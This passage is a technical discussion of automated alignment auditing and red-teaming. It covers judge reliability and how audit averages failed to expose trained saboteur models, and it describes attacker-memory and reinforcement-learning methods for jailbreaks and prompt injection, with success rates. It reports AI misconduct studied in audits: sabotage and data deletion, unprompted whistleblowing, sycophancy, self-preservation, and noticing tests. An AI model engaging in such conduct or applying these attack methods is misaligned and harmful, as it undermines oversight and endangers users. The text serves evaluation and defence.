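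Anthropic cautions that Sonnet 4.5 tended to suspect it was being tested, so its scores in extreme scenarios, such as those about self-preservation, are probably slightly too low. Anthropic also notes that GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2 often got the format for tool calls wrong. An agent that can't use its tools properly has fewer ways to misuse them, and a judge could easily mistake that for good behaviour.

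The averages also depend heavily on the choice of seeds. Suppose 10 of the 111 seeds give a target a reason to deceive, and the target scores 8 on those and 1 on the rest, for an average of 1.6. If 50 seeds gave it a reason, the same target would average 4.2. Anthropic therefore treats the scores as comparisons between models that faced the same seeds.

Anthropic repeated the exercise in January 2026 with 181 seeds, two attackers and three judges, which produced 362 conversations and 1,086 scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 performed best.

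### What the summary should contain

An evaluator reads an episode summary to decide whether to open the transcript and what to believe about the target. (The attacker's notes for its own next attempt have a different purpose.) The summary needs enough detail for the reader to check its main claim without rereading everything. This is an invented example for the Nevada scenario:

> The attacker wrote a one-line generic system prompt and gave the target no tools or prefill. In branch 1, the target advised the user to speak to someone they trust (message 4). The attacker rolled back once and left out the savings. In branch 2, the target planned the route (message 7). At message 10 the user mentioned two nights without sleep, and the target replied that this "sounds like the start of an adventure" (message 11). The target never returned to the lack of sleep. The attacker ended the audit on turn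 9 of 30. The episode scored 6 for sycophancy and 7 for realism.

This summary gives the important events, where they happened, and the words the score depends on. It also records what the attacker supplied, what happened in the abandoned branch, and why the conversation ended. If it recorded only that the target had encouraged a manic user to travel, a reader couldn't tell that the target had been careful when the signs of mania were plainer.

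The full record should also name the judge model and the version of its scoring instructions. With both recorded, a tester can later have a different judge score the saved transcript. Petri allows this without rerunning the conversation.

### How summaries mislead

A summary can leave out the circumstances that made an action likely. In one conversation from the 2025 exercise, the target, GPT-4.1, controlled a city's water supply during a drought and emailed journalists about unfair distribution. In the published extract from Claude's summary, the target "autonomously decides" to do this. Bowman and colleagues add that the attacker's system prompt had promised the target full autonomy and that the attacker had slipped a file of press contacts into a tool result. The target chose to send the email, but the attacker had done much to suggest it.

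Summaries can easily omit abandoned branches. Petri's judge reads every branch, so its model needs a context window large enough to hold them all as well as the final conversation. Published examples often show less. As Anthropic states, the transcripts that accompany *Petri 2.0* show one branch each and omit some of the attacker's set-up. They illustrate what the tool can do, but they aren't enough to estimate how readily the target misbehaves, because any refusals on the other branches are missing.

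The attacker can also create the behaviour it reports. If it can prefill the target's replies, it may have written the opening words of an apparent confession itself. Leading questions have a similar effect. In Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing, the target was supposed to decide for itself whether to report wrongdoing, but the attacker sometimes gave it the role of an assistant and asked whether any authorities ought to know. A target that then suggested contacting them was mostly following instructions.

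When Gemini 2.5 Pro served as the attacker, it acted as if it were the target in about 10% of conversations and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30%. A judge that misses such an error may attribute the resulting confusion to the target.

### How reliable the judge is

Anthropic had judges score the same Petri transcripts twice and found correlations typically between 0.75 and 0.85. Scores this consistent are good enough for comparing averages over hundreds of conversations, where random errors largely cancel out, but less dependable for a single transcript near a cut-off. Averaging two scores from the same judge helps. If one score has a reliability of 0.8, the average of two has a reliability of about 0.89 by the standard Spearman–Brown formula.

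Gupta and colleagues also checked accuracy by labelling 40 Bloom transcripts by hand and comparing 11 judge models with their labels. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with them best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Agreement was closest for very low and very high scores. With only 40 transcripts, the true figure for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be between about 0.74 and 0.93. Both models also had an advantage, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes. A Bloom judge concentrates on one named behaviour, while a Petri judge has to consider dozens.

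Judge models differ a lot in how consistently they score. When Gupta and colleagues asked for five scores per transcript, Claude Sonnet 4's scores almost never changed, while GPT-5's varied widely on some behaviours. In the Petri pilot, o4-mini tended to give either 1 or 10 and to underrate worrying transcripts, and Anthropic advises against using it as the only judge.

Anthropic also found what it calls slight evidence that a judge may favour models from its own developer. GPT-5 rated GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as less misaligned than the other judges did, but its ratings of other companies' models were closer to theirs. Nobody compared these particular scores with human labels, so GPT-5's ratings of OpenAI models could have been accurate.

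Hiding the target's name from the judge, as Bowman and colleagues did, removes the most obvious cue to the target's identity, but it doesn't help if a judge finds its own habits reasonable. Using judges from several companies is a better safeguard. A tester should report each judge's scores separately, because an average would conceal their disagreement. Agreement between two Claude judges is weaker evidence than agreement between a Claude and a Gemini judge. In the pilot, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 agreed with each other more than any other pair did.

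### Pooling many conversations

A single open-ended conversation covers very little of what a model might do, so auditors run hundreds. In 2025, Anthropic described an agent built to do this, a forerunner of Petri. It held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel with models in which researchers had implanted unusual behaviours, and it uncovered 7 of the 10. With only ten cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 40% to 90%.

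Running many conversations helps most when the behaviour is rare. If a target does something worrying in 1% of conversations, 300 independent conversations have a 95% chance of containing at least one example, but someone still has to find it. If the judge also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless transcripts, the 300 conversations produce about three real cases and 15 false alarms. The 7 out of 10 result also depended on a person reviewing the large set of possibly worrying transcripts that the agent produced.

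Pooling usually has three stages. The judge scores and summarises each conversation, a program averages the scores and sorts the transcripts, and a person or another model writes an overall report. Each stage discards detail that the next can recover only by going back to the transcripts.

A second agent from the same project tried to find the hidden goal of a specially trained model. It had a broader set of tools, including some for examining the model's internal workings. In a single run, it succeeded 13% of the time and often fixated on an early hypothesis. The success rate rose to 42% when an outer agent pooled the findings of many parallel runs.

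For comparison, four independent runs with a 13% chance each would contain at least one success about 43% of the time, so much of the gain could come from having more attempts. The outer agent also had to recognise the right answer among several wrong ones, which is hard when the wrong answers are confident. Anthropic had developed its agents on this task, so the rate may be lower on other tasks.

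Implanted behaviours may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give ten models quirks of this kind, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from the ordinary model. The tenth model's quirk was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set for testing investigator agents, with 56 models covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour that the models do not disclose when asked directly.

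### The saboteurs that the averages missed

The clearest evidence about pooling comes from a blind test at Anthropic, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They did not train the models to hide this from an audit. The test also included two benign models.

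An internal version of Petri then audited all five models with the settings of a real pre-release audit. It produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds, along with average scores and an overall report. Bowman, who has the same role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs.

He classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company above 97%, and gave the benign models less than 50%. Working alone, the automated agent exposed only the most blatant saboteur. For the other two, the overall report contained no accusation, and their average scores were similar to those of the benign models.

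The agent's summaries and scores of individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage, and some transcripts included explicit statements of intent. But the overall report omitted these findings, and the averages hid them because all five models, including the benign ones, behaved erratically in many conversations.

A model's average score can stay nearly the same even when a few of its transcripts would be damning to anyone who read them. Suppose a saboteur scores 9 on 20 of its 2,100 transcripts, where a benign model would have scored 2. Its average rises by only 0.07. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across transcripts, the difference between the two models' averages has a standard error of about 0.06, nearly as large as the increase.

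Bowman found most of the incriminating examples by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. One useful scoring dimension, unprompted bizarre behaviour, wasn't specific to sabotage. An audit should therefore sort transcripts by several dimensions and put the worst ones, with their quotations, directly into the final report. It also helps to count extreme scores, as Anthropic did in its whistleblowing experiments, where it counted only transcripts that scored 9 or 10.

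The test was easy in some ways. The models sometimes sabotaged work openly, including in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the agent more chances to catch them. A model that made only plausible-looking mistakes, or behaved well whenever it suspected an audit, would be much harder to catch by reading individual transcripts. In another way the test was unusually hard, because automated totals work best when the normal model behaves very well. All five models had much higher misalignment scores than ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Treutlein and colleagues say that the averages alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign models had been as well behaved as Sonnet 4.5.

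### What system cards report

Anthropic publishes audit results of this kind in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 2,300 sessions per model from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, two per scenario. A separate judge model scores the sessions on roughly 30 dimensions. The attacker can rewind or restart, so one session may contain several conversations.

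*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the audit as the company's most comprehensive alignment test, with thousands of simulated scenarios, and reports the best results of any model so far. Anthropic has also extended its alignment testing to longer tasks and to scenarios based on real incidents. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), dated 22 September, covers multi-turn misuse tests separately. Despite its record audit result, Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in conversations about surveillance and influence operations, although it improved in those about biological weapons.

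The cards mainly compare a model with its predecessors. Anthropic presented Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on the audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on various measures. According to Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, the company claims that these newer models, released in November 2026, match or beat recent versions on most alignment measures. These rankings are informative only if all the models faced the same scenarios, turn limit and judge. Meridian Labs warns that even changing the scoring instructions partway through invalidates a comparison.

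The number of sessions also doesn't indicate how long the conversations were. For the 2025 exercise, Bowman and colleagues report about 1,000 conversations of 32 messages and 250 of 80 messages for each model, or 16 and 40 turns as counted here. They averaged the two groups together, with short conversations making up 80% of the total. A behaviour that appeared in half of the long conversations and none of the short ones would have a pooled rate of 10%. Reporting the two lengths separately would show that the behaviour depends on long conversations.

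## Passing written summaries and memories to the next episode

An attacker can also write summaries for its own use, which only need to improve its next attempt. The tester decides whether the attacker may keep these summaries and for how long. If the attacker discards them when it moves to a new goal, they count toward the previous goal's budget, as restarts do. If it keeps them for the whole test, every later result depends partly on the earlier episodes.

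### How much the attacker keeps

| What the attacker keeps | Tokens added to its context | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Everything, so it may repeat a failed attempt |
| The last outcome | About 10 | Why the attempt succeeded or failed |
| A written reflection | About 30 for a 20-word lesson | Exact wording, the order of events, and anything the writer overlooked |
| A full transcript | 2,500 for five chat turns of 500 tokens; often over 100,000 for a coding agent | Nothing, but the useful details are hard to find |
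| A searchable library | Only the entries that the search returns | Whatever the search misses |

The attacker model processes its notes again on every turn, as it does the conversation. Without caching, three five-turn transcripts add 75,000 tokens to a ten-turn episode, nearly three times as many as the conversation, while three 20-word lessons add about 900.

Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, measured how much of such a record an agent uses, though their agents repaired software and did not attack anything. Each agent received a record of an earlier, related repair, and the researchers counted how many of the file and function names in it the agent later mentioned. Agents mentioned 27% of the names in a raw transcript of about 111,000 tokens, 46% of those in a 390-token summary, and 65% of those in a 540-token document with fixed headings.

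The agent still mentioned more names per run with the transcript (18) than with the document (8), but the transcript was about 200 times as long. It also raised the cost of a task by 70% without noticeably increasing the share of bugs fixed. The agent may mention a name without relying on it, so these counts are only a rough guide to usefulness.

### Reflexion: a lesson after each trial

The written reflection comes from *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023), a method for agents that attempt the same task several times. Each trial has three stages:

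1. The actor, a language model, attempts the task. The record of what it did and observed is its short-term memory.
2. The evaluator scores the attempt.
3. The self-reflection model reads the record and the score and writes a lesson in ordinary language. The lesson goes into long-term memory, and the actor reads it before the next trial.

The actor can get a hint about what to change from a sentence, but not from a score of 0. The method also doesn't change the model's weights, so it works with a model the tester can only reach through a paid interface.

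Later versions keep the memory small. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) keeps three lessons and drops the oldest when a fourth is added, even if the oldest was the most useful. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) gives five lessons as an example maximum and specifies a length of about 20 words or fewer for each. In *Competence-Aware AI Agents with Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (2024), the agent also reflects on its successes.

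*Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) warns that an agent may stick with a poor approach if its reflection misses the real cause of a failure. For example, an attacker could blame the wording of its last message when the target had become suspicious three turns earlier. It would then reword the last message on every later attempt and keep failing.

### GALA: one memory for tactics, another for wording

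Reflexion's lessons concern one task, but a red-teaming attacker has many goals, and some lessons apply to more than one. *Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives its attacker, GALA, two memories with different lifetimes. GALA starts with six known types of tactic.

- After a trial that the attacker considers a success, it looks for new tactics in the conversation and adds them to a knowledge base that lasts for the whole test. It also revises a guide to which tactics suit which kinds of goal.
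- After a failed trial, it writes advice on wording and uses this only for further attempts at the same goal.

Chen, Yu and colleagues made this split because they worried about overfitting. They expect tactics to carry over between goals, but think a long-term memory for wording could do harm by preserving details that worked only once. GALA uses both memories whenever it plans a message.

They tested it on the 100 goals of JailbreakBench, with five turns per trial and a second trial if the attacker judged the first a failure. Against Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded on 80% of goals without learning, 83% with either memory alone, and 87% with both. Every version could run a second trial, so the gain didn't come from extra trials. GOAT, which received the same starting tactics but doesn't learn between episodes, also scored 80%.

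The gain is only seven goals out of 100, and its standard error would be about five points even if the results were independent. The experiment therefore suggests that memory helps but can't establish it. The three-point gains from the single memories could easily be chance.

### AutoDAN-Turbo: a library of strategies

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a much larger memory. Its attacker makes up to 150 attempts at improving a single prompt instead of holding a conversation, but the memory would work much the same way for whole episodes.

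1. **Warm-up.** The attacker works on 50 requests with an empty library, and the program logs each prompt, reply and score.
2. **Writing.** The program compares two logged attempts. If one scored higher, a language model describes what made the difference and names it as a strategy. The program stores the prompts and the gain in score. It files the entry under an embedding of the weaker reply, which is a list of numbers that lets a program compare texts by meaning.
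3. **Retrieval.** After each new reply, the program finds entries filed under similar replies and ranks them by their gain in score. The attacker thus sees what helped when a target last responded in a similar way.
4. **Use.** If the best gain is above 5 points, the attacker follows that strategy. It may combine strategies with gains between 2 and 5. If all the gains are below 2, the program tells it to avoid those strategies and try something else.
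5. **Updating.** The attacker goes through the 400 HarmBench requests five times, adding strategies as it goes. The program then freezes the library for the test.

Averaged over eight targets, the attacker succeeded on 57.7% of HarmBench requests with Llama-3-70B and 56.4% with the much smaller Gemma-7B. The next best method, Rainbow Teaming, reached 33.1%. Liu and colleagues allowed the other methods the same total iterations, so a larger search budget shouldn't explain the lead. But these comparisons don't include the same attacker with an empty library, so they don't show how much of the 24-point lead comes from memory.

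With the library, successful attacks took an average of 6.7 queries at test time, compared with about 52 for two older methods. This count excludes the queries used to build the library, which could reach 300,000 over five passes through 400 requests at up to 150 attempts each.

### RedCodeAgent: the same attacker with and without memory

In *RedCodeAgent*, each memory entry holds the risk scenario and description, the full trajectory, the final evaluation, and a self-reflection on the whole attack. The trajectory includes each tool the attacker used, why it chose that tool and how long the tool took. The program adds an entry after every success, before the next task begins, and stores no failures.

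At the start of a task, it ranks the stored entries by

similarity of scenario + similarity of description − 0.02 × length of trajectory

and gives the attacker the top three. The length penalty favours quick attacks.

The attacker went through 810 test cases in the same shuffled order with and without memory. Against OpenCodeInterpreter, the original requests succeeded 55.5% of the time when sent unchanged, the attacker without memory succeeded 61.2% of the time, and the attacker with memory succeeded 70.3% of the time. Against an agent built on the ReAct method, the corresponding rates were 56.7%, 68.0% and 77.8%. Against OpenCodeInterpreter, memory therefore added 9.1 percentage points, more than the 5.7 points from all the attacker's other advantages combined.

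The attacker seems to need very few examples. In a version with more tools, retrieving one memory entry gave 68.8%, three gave 69.6% and five gave 70.5%. Starting with 36 selected successes didn't help, giving 70.9% compared with 72.5% for an empty memory. The paper suggests that the attacker finds workable approaches by itself, and its early successes may then make the preloaded ones redundant.

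The tool's "independent" mode still passes memory entries between the 30 cases within each risk scenario, but not between the 27 scenarios.

### What a note should contain

A useful note lies somewhere between a 20-word lesson and a full trajectory. This invented record comes from a test of whether a shop's assistant obeys an instruction to keep its replies under 100 words:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
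| Goal class | Breaking a length rule |
| Target version | Assistant 3.2, system prompt of 4 May |
| Turns used | 4 of 10 |
| End reason | `judge_stop`, confirmed by a word count |
| What changed the target's behaviour | Three answers in prose stayed under 100 words. The first request for a table produced 160 words. |
| Confidence | Low. Seen once, and the table request also covered more products. |

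The confidence entry keeps the attacker from treating a guess as a rule. The table or the extra products may have caused the long reply. On its next attempt, the attacker can ask for a table with a single product to help determine which. If the note contained only "ask for tables", the attacker would have no reason to check.

When the attacker reads a note also matters. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ADAMEM*, point out that most agent memories are read once, at the start of an episode, and become less relevant as the task goes on. Their agent can retrieve past experience again during the task and write itself new advice. This improved results by up to a relative 13% on simulated household tasks and 11% on simulated shopping, compared with fixed memories. Neither task is adversarial, but an attacker in a long conversation faces the same problem, because advice about how to open is of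 little use on turn eight.

### Memory can burden a strong agent

REM, the coding-agent system, stores each finished repair as a document of about 270 tokens, arranged by stage: locating the fault, understanding it, fixing it and checking the fix. A new agent receives the most relevant document at the start. If one of its checks fails, it also receives the detailed edits from that repair. The program removes these edits after one turn.

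With Claude Sonnet 4.5, over three runs of 99 tasks, agents fixed 27.6% of bugs with REM and 24.9% without memory. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.22), though REM was ahead in all three runs and cost 17% less. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues then tried other models:

| Model | No memory | Short document only | Full REM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 24.2% | 21.2% |
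| Sonnet 4.5, first run | 23.2% | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 31.3% | 32.3% | 31.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 47.5% | 39.4% | 40.4% |
| Sonnet 5 | 52.5% | 50.5% | 47.5% |

The short document helped the three weaker models slightly and made the two strongest worse. Poor retrieval can't fully explain this, because both strong models still did worse than with no memory when they were given the document the benchmark labels as relevant. The researchers think the old solution displaces reasoning that would have found the fault unaided.

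Each row is a single run of 99 tasks, and Sonnet 5's two-point loss with the document is well within chance. The pattern across models is suggestive at best. It is also unknown whether it carries over to red-teaming, since a bug usually stays the same until someone fixes it, while a target can respond differently each time. The pattern is still a good reason to follow the advice in *REM* and run a short pilot without memory for each model, because keeping an old library might make an upgraded attacker weaker.

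### Successes only, and successes that never happened

A memory that stores only successes has no record of how often an approach failed. Suppose one approach worked in 2 of 40 attempts and another in 2 of 2. Each leaves two entries, so the attacker can't tell which is better. RedCodeAgent and ADAMEM both store only successes. AutoDAN-Turbo can at least warn the attacker against strategies with small gains. A simple fix is to store the number of attempts, including failures, beside each lesson.

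Lessons can also rest on a judge's mistake. If an attack is wrongly recorded in memory as a success, it can mislead the attacker in every later episode that retrieves it. Human reviewers agreed with 90.5% of the malware-writing successes that RedCodeAgent's language-model judge reported. If the memory stored all of them, about one in ten of those entries described an attack that hadn't worked. The risk is smaller in the 810-case experiment, where a script checked what the code had done, for instance by testing whether a file the attacker wanted deleted still existed.

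GALA's attacker decides whether its own attacks have succeeded. When Chen, Yu and colleagues let it retry each goal until it classified an attempt as successful, a separate judge accepted only 91% of the results. The attacker had counted the remaining nine goals as successes too, and each of those trials could have added a tactic to the knowledge base. A weaker attacker sometimes made the opposite mistake of recording partial compliance as a refusal, which would leave it with advice for fixing a message that had partly worked.

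The tester can prevent much of this by letting only confirmed successes into memory. The second judge then has to run before the next episode starts, which slows the test down.

AutoDAN-Turbo's writing rule has a related weakness. It treats a higher score as evidence of a better strategy, but the scoring model could have been wrong about either attempt. The description of the warm-up also seems to allow the two attempts to concern different requests, in which case the higher score might only mean that one request was easier.

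### Repetition and stale lessons

Memory can narrow an attacker's search, much as reinforcement learning did in the 2022 experiment. When an approach works, it enters the library. The attacker then retrieves and reuses it, and another success adds a second, similar entry. Once near-copies fill the top three retrieval results, the attacker no longer sees the alternatives. Its success rate may then rise even though it finds fewer different weaknesses.

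GALA's results show no such narrowing. Its diversity score was 0.24 with both memories and 0.22 without. However, the score compares successful attacks on the same goal across three runs, so it wouldn't reveal an attacker that used one approach on all 100 goals. AutoDAN-Turbo shows its summarising model the existing strategies and asks it not to define them again. A tester can also limit how many retrieved entries share an approach, or run some episodes without retrieval to look for new approaches.

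Lessons may also go out of date when the developer updates the target. Suppose an attacker's library contains only three approaches and the developer blocks all of them. The attacker keeps retrieving them and failing, so the new version looks much safer than it would if tested with an attacker that started with an empty library. If testers record the target version in each note, they can find old lessons and retest a sample before relying on the rest.

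Some lessons appear to carry over to a new target. Liu and colleagues took a library of 21 strategies from attacks on Llama-2-7B and used it unchanged against Gemini Pro, where success ranged from 48.0% to 64.4% depending on the attacker model. There was no matching run with an empty library, so it isn't clear how much the old strategies contributed. Similarly, *REM* doesn't measure how well stored fixes keep working as a codebase changes.

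### Leakage from development goals to test goals

AutoDAN-Turbo froze its library during the test, but it had built the library by attacking the same HarmBench requests. A library entry can contain a prompt that already worked on a test request. The reported success rate therefore measures an attacker that has practised on the test requests. This is realistic for someone who keeps attacking the same few goals, but the rate is weaker evidence of how well the attack works on new ones.

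Liu and colleagues also tested the library on requests from other collections, and success fell by less than 4%. The small drop is reassuring, but if the new requests were easier, that could hide a larger loss from the lack of practice on them. Collections of harmful requests also overlap, so a newly worded request can still cover a familiar subject.

The tester should divide goals into development and test sets by subject before building the memory. If a goal about breaking a length rule is in the development set, a reworded version of it shouldn't be in the test set. Removing exact duplicates isn't enough, because retrieval by similarity is designed to find near-duplicates.

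### Why the order of episodes matters

Episodes that share a growing memory are not independent, even if the target is perfectly reset between them. For example, an attacker might have an easy goal and a hard one that it can achieve only after learning from the easy one. With the same target, the attacker's success rate is 100% if the easy goal comes first, but 50% if the hard goal comes first, because it then achieves only the easy one.

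In a longer test, one lucky success early on can raise the results of many later episodes. If n episodes each succeed with probability p, and c is the average correlation between their results, the variance of the measured success rate is

p(1 − p) / n × [1 + (n − 1)c]

With 100 episodes, a 70% success rate and no correlation between episodes, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points. A correlation of 0.05 raises it to 11.2 points. Adding more goals reduces the error less than it would if the episodes were uncorrelated, because they all depend on the same chance results early in the run. The tester can't reliably estimate the correlation from a single run and has to repeat the whole test, each time with a new memory.

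RedCodeAgent's nine-point gain on OpenCodeInterpreter would be nearly four standard errors if the 810 cases were independent. But all the cases in the memory run drew on one growing memory, so the true standard error could be considerably larger. The similar gain against the ReAct agent makes chance a less likely explanation.

The paper concludes that order has little effect, because its shuffled run scored lower than its "independent" run against OpenCodeInterpreter (70.3% versus 72.5%) but higher against the other target. This comparison seems to rest on one shuffle per target, and it changes both the order of the cases and whether memories pass between scenarios. Five or ten different shuffles with everything else fixed would show much more clearly how much order affects the result.

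### Freezing, shuffling and running without memory

A tester can avoid most of these problems by separating learning from measurement:

1. Build the memory on development goals, then freeze it and store a fingerprint of the contents. During the test, the attacker can read the memory but can't add to it, so one test episode no longer affects the next through memory.
2. If possible, build several memories from different shuffles of the development goals and test each one. Results from one frozen memory describe that memory. The spread across several shows how much luck went into building it.
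3. If the purpose is to measure learning itself, let the memory grow during the test, but shuffle the goals and repeat the whole test in several orders, starting each time with an empty memory. Shuffling doesn't make the episodes independent. It keeps one kind of goal from always coming last and benefiting from everything the attacker has learned.
4. Run the same attacker without memory, on the same goals and with the same turn limit, retries and judges. Notes on earlier attempts at the same goal count as memory too, so this arm has to discard them between retries.
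5. Add a run with irrelevant notes of the same length. In *REM*, an unrelated summary left the share of bugs fixed at 23.2%, the same as in the matching run without memory, so extra text alone made no visible difference there.
6. Count the cost of building the memory. If it took 200 development episodes and the test has 100 goals with one episode each, the attacker used 300 episodes in all. A second no-memory arm with three episodes per goal would show whether restarts are a better use of the same budget.

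The drawback of freezing the memory is that the attacker can no longer adapt to its current target. When Liu and colleagues let the Llama-2-7B library keep growing, success rose by 0.8 to 4.9 points for every attacker except Llama-2-7B itself, which found no new strategies. Part of that gain may come from practice on the test requests, so it probably overstates how much freezing the memory reduces success on new goals.

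Publishing the frozen memory would let others repeat the test, but it may also give them a collection of working attacks. The RedCodeAgent team restricts access to its accumulated memory for this reason. A tester who withholds the memory can still publish its fingerprint, the number of entries, the development goals and the rules for writing and retrieval. The tester can also publish the result of the no-memory arm, which anyone can try to reproduce without the memory.

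## Carrying experience over in the attacker's weights

An attacker can also carry experience between episodes in its weights, the numbers inside the model that determine what it writes. After training, it can start every episode with an empty context and still attack better than it did a thousand episodes earlier. This method needs no retrieval step or extra tokens, but the tester needs access to a model that can be trained.

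Lessons are harder to manage in weights than in notes. A tester can find and check the entry about tables and long replies in a written library, but no line in the weights corresponds to that lesson. If a lesson rests on a judge's mistake, the tester can delete the note, but has to return a trained attacker to an earlier saved copy, losing everything it has learned since. Training on one successful approach also makes other approaches rarer across all goals, because the same weights produce every message. The 2022 attacker that put one word into most of its questions is an extreme case.

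If the attacker's weights keep changing during a test, later episodes depend on earlier ones, just as they do with a growing memory, even if every episode starts with an empty context. The tester should freeze the weights too, and record which saved copy of them the test used.

### A separate reward for each goal

In the 2022 experiment, testers could get varied attacks that rarely worked or effective attacks that were nearly identical. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to get both variety and effectiveness in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They used a language model to produce a varied list of goals, then used reinforcement learning to train the attacker to achieve them.

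They tested this on two kinds of failure. The first was indirect prompt injection, in which a webpage or a tool's output contains instructions that the user never gave. GPT-4 Turbo wrote these goals from a few examples. The second was harmful content. A language model turned messages from an existing collection of human attacks into goals for this test.

Each goal had its own criterion. For example, if the goal is to make the target urge the user to exercise daily, a judge model is asked whether the reply does so, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "yes". Prompt injection needs individual criteria because no general classifier can recognise the failure. A reply written like a pirate, for instance, is a failure if the instruction came from a webpage but not if it came from the user.

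### Ten attempts at one goal

"Multi-step" in the title refers to successive attempts, not to turns of one conversation. The attacker writes an attack, and the target replies without seeing any earlier attempt. The training program then reports whether the attack worked and prompts the attacker for a different one with the same goal. Each attempt is thus a separate one-turn episode, but the attacker sees all its earlier attempts and their results. The attacker made five attempts per goal in training and ten in the test.

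From the second attempt on, the reward includes a term for being different:

diversity = 1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attempt)

If a new attack has similarities of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4 to the three before it, its diversity is 0.1. The attacker can't make up for nearly copying its second attempt by differing from the first and third. In one version, Beutel and colleagues removed the part of the similarity measure that reflects the goal's subject, so the diversity term mainly compares style.

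The full reward is a product:

reward = success × closeness to an example × diversity × brevity

The example is a simple, usually ineffective attack supplied with the goal. Rewarding similarity to it, which happens only on the first attempt, keeps attacks on different goals from becoming alike. Multiplying the reward terms stops the attacker from neglecting any one of them. An attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for diversity gets a reward of 0.09 if the other terms are 1, whereas the average of those two scores would be 0.5.

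The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5. Success rates and diversity scores are averages over the ten attempts, and a higher diversity score means more varied attacks.

| Attacker | Injection: success | Injection: diversity (overall / style) | Harmful content: success | Harmful content: diversity (overall / style) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, without training | 2% | 0.23 / 0.78 | 1% | 0.24 / 0.67 |
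| Trained for success only | not tested | not tested | 96% | 0.02 / 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward | not tested | not tested | 69% | 0.08 / 0.21 |
| Generated goals, single-step training | 32% | 0.21 / 0.56 | 89% | 0.11 / 0.31 |
| Generated goals, multi-step training | 42% | 0.20 / 0.50 | 86% | 0.15 / 0.38 |
| The same, rewarded for style diversity | 35% | 0.20 / 0.62 | 79% | 0.14 / 0.48 |

On harmful content, the last attacker's success rate was 17 points lower than that of the attacker trained for success only, but its style diversity was nearly ten times as high. Both the success-only and the multi-step attackers reached 100% when only the best of the ten attempts counted, so that figure alone doesn't show the difference between them.

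The evidence for multi-step training is weaker on prompt injection. Style diversity rose from 0.56 to at most 0.62, a gain smaller than the 0.15 spread among three separately trained copies of the single-step attacker. Beutel and colleagues do find that multi-step attackers, unlike the others, become more varied from one attempt to the next. But most of the variety in this test seems to come from the generated goals.

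The high success rates on harmful content come from OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that flags harmful text of any kind. But the single-step attacker met the criteria for its assigned goal on 15% of attempts, and the multi-step attackers did so on 3%. The attackers had largely learned to ignore the assigned goal and produce text the classifier would flag.

The reward made this possible because, for harmful content, its success term averaged the goal's criterion and the classifier's score, so an attack unrelated to the goal could still earn 0.5. Multiplying the two, as SEMA does with its alignment factor, would have reduced that to zero. Beutel and colleagues mention multiplication as an option, but they found that rewards close to zero hurt training, and an attacker that rarely achieves its goal at first would get many of those. The prompt injection attackers were trained without a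 second classifier and didn't develop this problem.

### Novelty compared with the whole history

Hong and colleagues (2024) introduced the curiosity reward in the table. Their attacker gets a higher reward for messages that differ from everything it has written during training, not just from recent attempts at one goal. This is a natural remedy for collapse, but when Beutel and colleagues tested it, results varied across the three trained copies, with a spread of 42 points around the 69% average. The attacks also looked fairly uniform to a human reader, even though their diversity score was four times that of the success-only attacker.

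Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, explain one way this reward can fail. Part of it depends on the average similarity between a new message and the whole history, and each new message changes that average less as the history grows. Suppose the history has 1,000 messages and the attacker finds one with a similarity of only 0.2 to all of them. It then repeats that message until the history contains 16 copies. The average similarity of the next copy is

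(1,000 × 0.2 + 16 × 1) / 1,016 ≈ 0.21

The novelty reward has hardly changed, so the attacker can keep repeating its unusual message. Zhao and colleagues instead compare each message with only its 16 nearest neighbours. Here those would be the 16 copies, with an average similarity of 1, so the attacker would get no novelty reward for repeating the message.

DiveR-CT also stops rewarding extra harm above a threshold. Once the attacks are harmful enough on average, the attacker can increase its reward only by making them more varied. Training automatically adjusts the weight on harm to keep the average near the threshold.

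At almost the same success rate (about 87%), DiveR-CT scored 0.75 for variety of wording, compared with 0.57 for the curiosity reward and 0.04 for training on success alone. The nearest-neighbour comparison probably explains only a little of this difference. When Zhao and colleagues replaced it with the whole-history average, DiveR-CT's score for variety of wording fell from 0.83 to 0.79 at a 69% success rate, and one measure of variety in meaning improved.

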